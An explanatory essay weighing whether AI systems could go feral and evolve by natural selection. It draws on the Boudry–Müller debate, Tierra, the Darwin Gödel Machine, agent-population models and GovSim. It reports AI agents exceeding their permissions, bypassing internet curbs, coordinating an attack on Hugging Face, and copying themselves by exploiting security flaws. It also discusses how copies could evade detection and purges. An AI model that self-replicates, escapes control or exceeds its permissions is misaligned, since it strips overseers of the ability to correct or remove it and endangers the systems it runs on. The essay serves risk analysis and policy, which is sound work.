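Testing can miss failures that are rare per task but happen daily once a model is widely used. Suppose a model fails dangerously on one task in 100,000, and its developer tests it on 10,000 tasks. The developer has a 90% chance of seeing no failures. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, about ten of them will end in a dangerous failure. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 100,000, the developer would need about 300,000 tests without a failure, and the test tasks would have to resemble customers'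 tasks.

Boudry replies that breeders have always worked this way. Only recent methods, such as gene editing and embryo selection, let them choose an organism's underlying biology directly. He accepts that developers probably can't see inside future AI systems, and that this is "not without risk", but he considers this a return to an older kind of engineering.

His reply shows that selecting by outward traits can work, and the long history of tame dogs is evidence for it. But the risk is larger with AI because developers make exact copies. A breeder who overlooks a dangerous trait in one puppy may endanger a household, while a flaw in a widely used model is present in every copy. Copying also has an advantage, since a single correction can reach all the copies the developer still controls.

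Removing only the faults that people detect can leave behind the ones that they do not.

### When is it worth stopping?

Developers have to decide whether to stop without yet knowing how serious a problem is. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, an international statement on the environment. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. They say society should regulate evolvable AI now because the worst outcomes experts consider possible include the collapse of society.

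Boudry objects that the principle counts the risks of a new technology but not its benefits. When Denmark suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over fears of blood clots, for example, it withheld protection from COVID-19, which caused far more clots than the vaccine did. But he accepts that a stricter rule can make sense when the possible harm is catastrophic and irreversible.

Comparing the possible losses takes account of both concerns. If a pause does one unit of harm and would prevent a collapse that does 50, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of collapse is above 2%. Estimating that chance is the hard part. The losses can also fall on different people from the benefits. Lower cod limits would have cut fishers' incomes immediately, while most of the gain would have come years later.

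AI companies have shown that they can stop despite commercial pressure to continue. Within a month of tracing the Hugging Face attack to its agents, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside security tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

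OpenAI went further after the incident on September 20. It stopped the affected training run, then said it would pause all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to the contact with the outside chatbot (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), while the Associated Press linked it to the summer incidents in which agents had probed US government sites.

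Monitoring succeeded most clearly with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, and Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the release (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI found the failure and acted before customers could use the model, whereas in the earlier cases it responded only after a release or a breach.

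A pause also has to last long enough. OpenAI says it will resume the training it paused in September only when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, so the company that loses money during the pause also decides when to end it. Canada's government similarly had to decide when to reopen the cod fishery. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) suggests that reopening it too early may have slowed the cod's recovery.

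## When would AI systems themselves evolve by natural selection?

A company can pause training or withdraw a model only while it controls the copies. If AI systems copied themselves and competed without people choosing which versions lasted, natural selection would act on them directly, as it does on feral farm animals. People could no longer count on discarding the dangerous ones.

### What a feral population would need

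Copies would have to appear without human approval. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports that some models copied themselves in controlled tests, and Müller and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which models did so by exploiting security flaws. These tests did not show a population that keeps itself supplied with computing power, survives attempts to remove it, and goes on copying itself for many generations.

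The copies would also have to inherit differences. Exact copies of a model's parameters provide no variation for selection, but an AI agent also has written instructions, stored memories and software tools, which can change while it works. Rana and Singh cite Continual Harness, a recent system in which an agent improves its own instructions, skills and memory during a single continuous run. A copy that received these improvements would inherit what its parent had learned, whereas animals cannot inherit learning through their genes. So the means of inheritance exist, although people still decide what most new systems receive.

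AI systems would also have to compete for something scarce, such as computing time or the money to rent it. People currently allocate both. But criminals already take over other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, and *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) suggests that AI agents could similarly use stolen access to run more agents.

The last requirement is enough generations, and the number needed depends on what has to evolve. Losing a safeguard might take only one round of selection, whereas Boudry expects a real instinct for self-preservation to take thousands or even millions. With a new version every few months, commercial models would need centuries to go through the 768 generations that Yudkowsky calculated for a useful gene, but an agent that copied itself every hour would need only 32 days.

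Sources disagree about what evolution by natural selection requires. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter condition: computers could evolve into humanity's successors only if they replicated completely without human help and kept getting better at it. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to argue that selection doesn't require reproduction at all. If that is right, AI systems that are hard to switch off could become a larger share of all AI systems by outlasting the others. Copying would still make a large difference, because it multiplies a successful variant instead of only preserving it.

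### Parasites that nobody designed

Self-copying programs have met all four requirements inside a simulated computer. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a digital world that the biologist Tom Ray built for such programs. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and put it into a block of memory with room for about 750 programs of that size. Each program received small slices of processor time in turn and used them to copy itself. The simulated processors occasionally made mistakes, so some copies differed from the original.

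Ray set no goal and gave the programs no scores. A program that left more copies became more common, whatever its method.

Parasites soon appeared that exploited neighbouring programs to avoid the work of copying themselves. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that other programs then evolved immunity, and new parasites evolved ways around it. Hyper-parasites exploited the parasites in turn and drove them extinct. Next came programs that could reproduce only in cooperating groups, followed by cheats that invaded the groups. Evolution also made the programs 5.75 times as efficient within a few hours.

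Müller and colleagues conclude from such experiments that selfish replication "reliably gives rise to cheating, parasitism, deception, and manipulation" (quoted in The NESS's *Evolving AI*, 2026). Tierra is good evidence for the cheating and parasitism, but it is not an example of evolutionary suicide. The simulator allocated processor time regardless of what the programs did, so no variant could use up the supply they all depended on.

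Ray's programs couldn't escape, because they ran only on a simulated computer with its own language. He chose this design partly because he worried that programs evolving on real computers might be hard to eradicate. But he also doubted that programs written in ordinary machine code would evolve much, since almost any random change to such code breaks it. For the same reason, he wrote that computer viruses could replicate but probably not evolve.

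Language models weaken that second safeguard. They can rewrite a program on purpose and often leave it working, so a line of programs would no longer depend on lucky accidents for working changes. The first replicator can also arise without anyone writing it, at least in a toy world. *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, 2026) describes self-replication that arises spontaneously and then changes how the programs evolve to solve problems.

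### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Both sides of the debate have focused on a borderline case, the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system repeats four steps.

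1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. High scorers have a better chance, agents that already have many offspring have a lower one, and no agent's chance is zero.
2. The parent reads the record of its own test results and proposes an improvement.
3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent takes a coding test. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

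The archive began with one simple agent. After 80 rounds, the best score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The language models inside the agents stayed the same, so all the inherited change was in the code around them, such as better tools for editing files.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with self-improvement switched off, so that the original agent wrote every new version, and it did worse. It also did worse without the archive, when each new agent could build only on the latest one. So the agents seem to have become better at producing successors, which is a large part of what worries Müller and colleagues. They see the system as "edging closer" to an ecosystem because it explores without a fixed end point and improves its own ability to improve.

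Boudry still counts this as breeding, because people chose the tests, and he notes that none of the agents reproduces outside the experiment. He could add that Zhang and colleagues set the rule for choosing parents and did not let the agents change it. They also ran everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep programs away from other computers.

The machine's agents would evolve by natural selection if they could gain offspring other than by doing well on the tests, for instance by altering the rule that picks parents or by starting copies elsewhere. Researchers have already loosened some of the constraints. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides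 its search by the performance of whole lines of descent. People still supply its measure of success, but they now select directly for the ability to produce good descendants.

### How close is feral AI?

Boudry made his case in a commentary for the journal PNAS, and Müller and colleagues replied on 2 July 2026. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is.

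Müller and colleagues say that AI systems have already copied themselves without being told to. They concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but argue that it opens the way to an ecosystem. Their April paper sounds more cautious. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, the paper states that no known agent is capable of full self-replication and that people still provide the upkeep. Both statements can be true if copying a model to another machine counts as self-replication but not as *full* self-replication. The difference matters because a program that depends on people for upkeep will die out when they stop providing it.

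Open Forum takes a position between the two, saying that today's models already meet the basic conditions for evolution. But languages and technologies meet them too, so we can't use these conditions to tell whether anything is about to escape.

In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the origin of COVID-19. Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had been evolving in wild animals for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. They replied that they had meant that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases arise, and that stricter rules could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped all those routes in advance, and he expects dangerous kinds of feral AI to be just as hard to predict. If he is right, that is a reason to restrict self-copying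 in general instead of waiting to identify the dangerous kinds.

Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, and he thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral through an accident or a malicious release. A reader of his essay suggests that feral AI might keep much of the docility that people had trained into it, just as feral dogs, which descend from tame ones, still wag their tails. That docility would help at first, but it would last only as long as less docile copies had no advantage.

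Rana and Singh's proposal would give regulators something to check. They would assess five properties of an AI system:

- whether it can copy itself or start new agents;
- whether changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code persist in later versions;
- whether it has a way of producing new variants;
- what rewards or pressures decide which variants last;
- what it can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

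Under Rana and Singh's proposal, developers of high-impact agents would keep records of each system's ancestry. They could not release agents able to rent cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves unsupervised, and every variant would need a revocable signature. Rana and Singh call these rules thresholds, but they are mostly prohibitions, and the letter gives no figures. A regulator could use it to identify which abilities to look for, but not to judge how much of each is too much.

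### A threshold in the number of agents

Crawley and Tanaka do propose a number to measure. In their model, agents cooperate in attempts to gain access to more computing, and they start additional agents whenever an attempt succeeds. The number of agents, $N$, changes at the rate

$$\tau \frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\, p(N) - \mu]$$

Here $\tau$ is the average length of an attempt and $p(N)$ is the chance that $N$ agents working together succeed. Each success adds $\kappa$ agents for every existing one. During each attempt, a fraction $\mu$ of the agents is lost because they run out of computing power or someone shuts them down. The population grows only if $p(N)$ is greater than $\mu/\kappa$.

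If agents work alone, each agent's chance of success doesn't depend on how many there are. But if agents succeed more often in larger groups, a population can shrink when it is small and grow when it is large. This is an Allee effect, like the one in the bacteria that shared an enzyme.

In one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples, 16 agents succeed in 10% of attempts but would need to succeed in 20% to maintain their population. Each doubling of the group reduces its chance of failure by only about 2.4%, but that is enough for a population of more than 463 to grow. Their formula shows that this threshold is very sensitive to the other numbers.

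| Situation | Agents needed for growth |
|---|---|
| The original example | 463 |
| A group of 16 succeeds 15% of the time | 90 |
| Agents are lost twice as fast | 1.7 million |

Doubling the rate of loss therefore raises the threshold several thousandfold, so quick shutdowns would help a great deal if the model is even roughly right, but nobody knows whether it is. Crawley and Tanaka chose the numbers for illustration and say their theory does not establish that current populations are near a threshold. They also assume that unused computing never becomes scarce.

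Whatever the exact figures, tests on a small group of agents can't show that a much larger group is safe. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security-related tasks cover groups of at most 16. Crawley and Tanaka suggest enlarging groups gradually in controlled environments and measuring how the groups' abilities change.

The model keeps the mix of agents fixed, so it does not include selection. A population could grow rapidly without evolving, and would then have far more copies in which useful changes could appear. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the likely next stage, in which copies that avoid detection or make money more efficiently replace those that do not.

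### Would feral AI destroy its hosts?

Boudry doubts that even this would end in catastrophe, because parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey. The chytrid fungus is an important counterexample. It infects the skin of many amphibian species, and biologists have linked it to numerous extinctions.

A parasite that depends on one host species usually dies out before the host does. Suppose each infected animal infects one other for every 100 animals living nearby. Among 500 animals, it infects five. Once fewer than 100 are left, it infects fewer than one on average, so the disease fades while some hosts are still alive. Strains that kill too quickly may also lose chances to spread, which can favour milder ones.

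A parasite with several hosts may face no such limit. For example, a rare frog might live beside a common species that carries a fungus without dying from it. Suppose the carriers fatally infect 30% of the rare frogs every year, however few remain, and the survivors increase their numbers by 20% when they breed. The rare population shrinks by 16% a year, falling from 1,000 frogs to about one in 40 years. The death of the last rare frog barely affects the fungus, because it lives on in the common species.

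The same reasoning explains some of the earlier models. Timid prey evolved to extinction only when their predators had other food. But dependence on one host doesn't always prevent extinction, since a sexually transmitted disease can keep spreading as its hosts become scarce.

Boudry himself mentions one exception, the several species of large animals that people hunted to extinction towards the end of the last ice age. He attributes these extinctions to a uniquely intelligent species facing large and dim-witted ones, and argues that feral AI, by contrast, would have to compete with tame AI on our side. But intelligence was probably only part of the reason. People who hunted mammoths could also eat other things, so they did not starve when the mammoths died out.

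We also see mainly the parasites whose hosts survived. A parasite that wiped out its only host would have died out too, so counting living host-parasite pairs makes restraint look more common than it has been.

The immediate hosts of feral AI would be computers, which are of many kinds and spread across many organizations. A population could therefore ruin one hospital's network and survive elsewhere, as the fungus does when one species of frog dies out. Humanity as a whole is better protected, but only while AI still depends on people for chips and electricity.

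A feral population might also destroy itself. Suppose many variants share a stolen network, and one uses more processing power to copy itself faster, which also makes the intrusion more obvious. That variant gains all the extra copies but shares the risk of removal with the others, so it can spread until the owner cleans every machine and the whole population is lost. This would be evolutionary suicide of the kind seen in cheating bacteria, and it would be good for people. It would be less likely if each variant had its own network, because a variant that used too much processing power would then cause only its own removal.

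### Why incomplete eradication can backfire

Owners would try to remove feral AI, but Müller and colleagues warn that any method not completely effective would select for copies that can evade it. They compare it with antibiotics, which kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply.

For example, suppose ten of 1,000 copies are hard to detect. A purge removes 99% of the ordinary copies and half of the hidden ones, leaving about ten ordinary copies and five hidden ones. Hidden copies now make up about a third of the population, up from 1%. If the survivors grow back to 1,000 and the owners repeat the same purge, about seven ordinary copies and 167 hidden ones remain. The second purge removes 83% of the population, compared with more than 98% the first time.

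This argument is sound, but it doesn't follow that eradication has to be perfect. If Crawley and Tanaka's threshold exists, a purge that leaves 400 agents in their original example is enough, because 400 agents cannot replace their losses. But the survivors may be more capable than the average agent was before the purge. If a group of 16 of them succeeded 15% of the time, the threshold would be 90, and 400 agents could replace their losses. An early purge is therefore better, because there are fewer agents to remove and they have had less time to vary.

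Boudry accepts that feral AI would be very hard to stamp out. He expects an arms race, as with computer viruses, which he considers the closest thing we have to feral AI. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection. Hackers gain a temporary advantage with a new virus until defenders update their software, and decades of this have not produced a catastrophe. Boudry thinks tame AI systems would help hunt down the feral ones, and that only a system improving too quickly for anyone to respond could win permanently.

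Defenders have kept up with computer viruses, which is encouraging, but their opponents have mostly been human programmers. When a virus stops working, a person usually has to write the next one. An agent that could write its own next version would remove that delay, so the history of viruses is little evidence of whether defenders could keep up with it. Defenders would have AI too, as Boudry says, so the outcome would depend on which side improved faster and how soon the defenders noticed the agent.

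### Overfishing without evolution

AI agents can ruin a shared resource without copying themselves or evolving. In 2024, Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested this with GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents fish in the same lake. Each month, the amount of fish they leave doubles, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes. The agents can talk between catches.

If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, half the fish remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock falls from 100 tonnes to 80 and then to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. Each ends up with 32 tonnes, compared with the 120 it would have caught over a year by taking 10 a month.

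Only the most powerful models of 2024 could keep the fishery going, and even the best did so in fewer than 54% of runs. Piatti and colleagues found that most models could not work out how their catches would affect the group in the long term. They did better when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did.

Newer results are more hopeful. In a 2025 replication, Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues found that large models could fish sustainably with or without this prompt, though small ones still needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models led the weaker ones to behave more like them. So the failure in GovSim came at least partly from a lack of ability, which better models can overcome. But greater ability alone would not remove the conflict between agents that work for rival owners.

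Skill at cooperation can also help agents do things nobody wants. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a message board to coordinate and share what they had learned about security flaws. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Agents that cooperate well might save a fishery, but in Crawley and Tanaka's model, fewer of them could also start a population that grows by itself.
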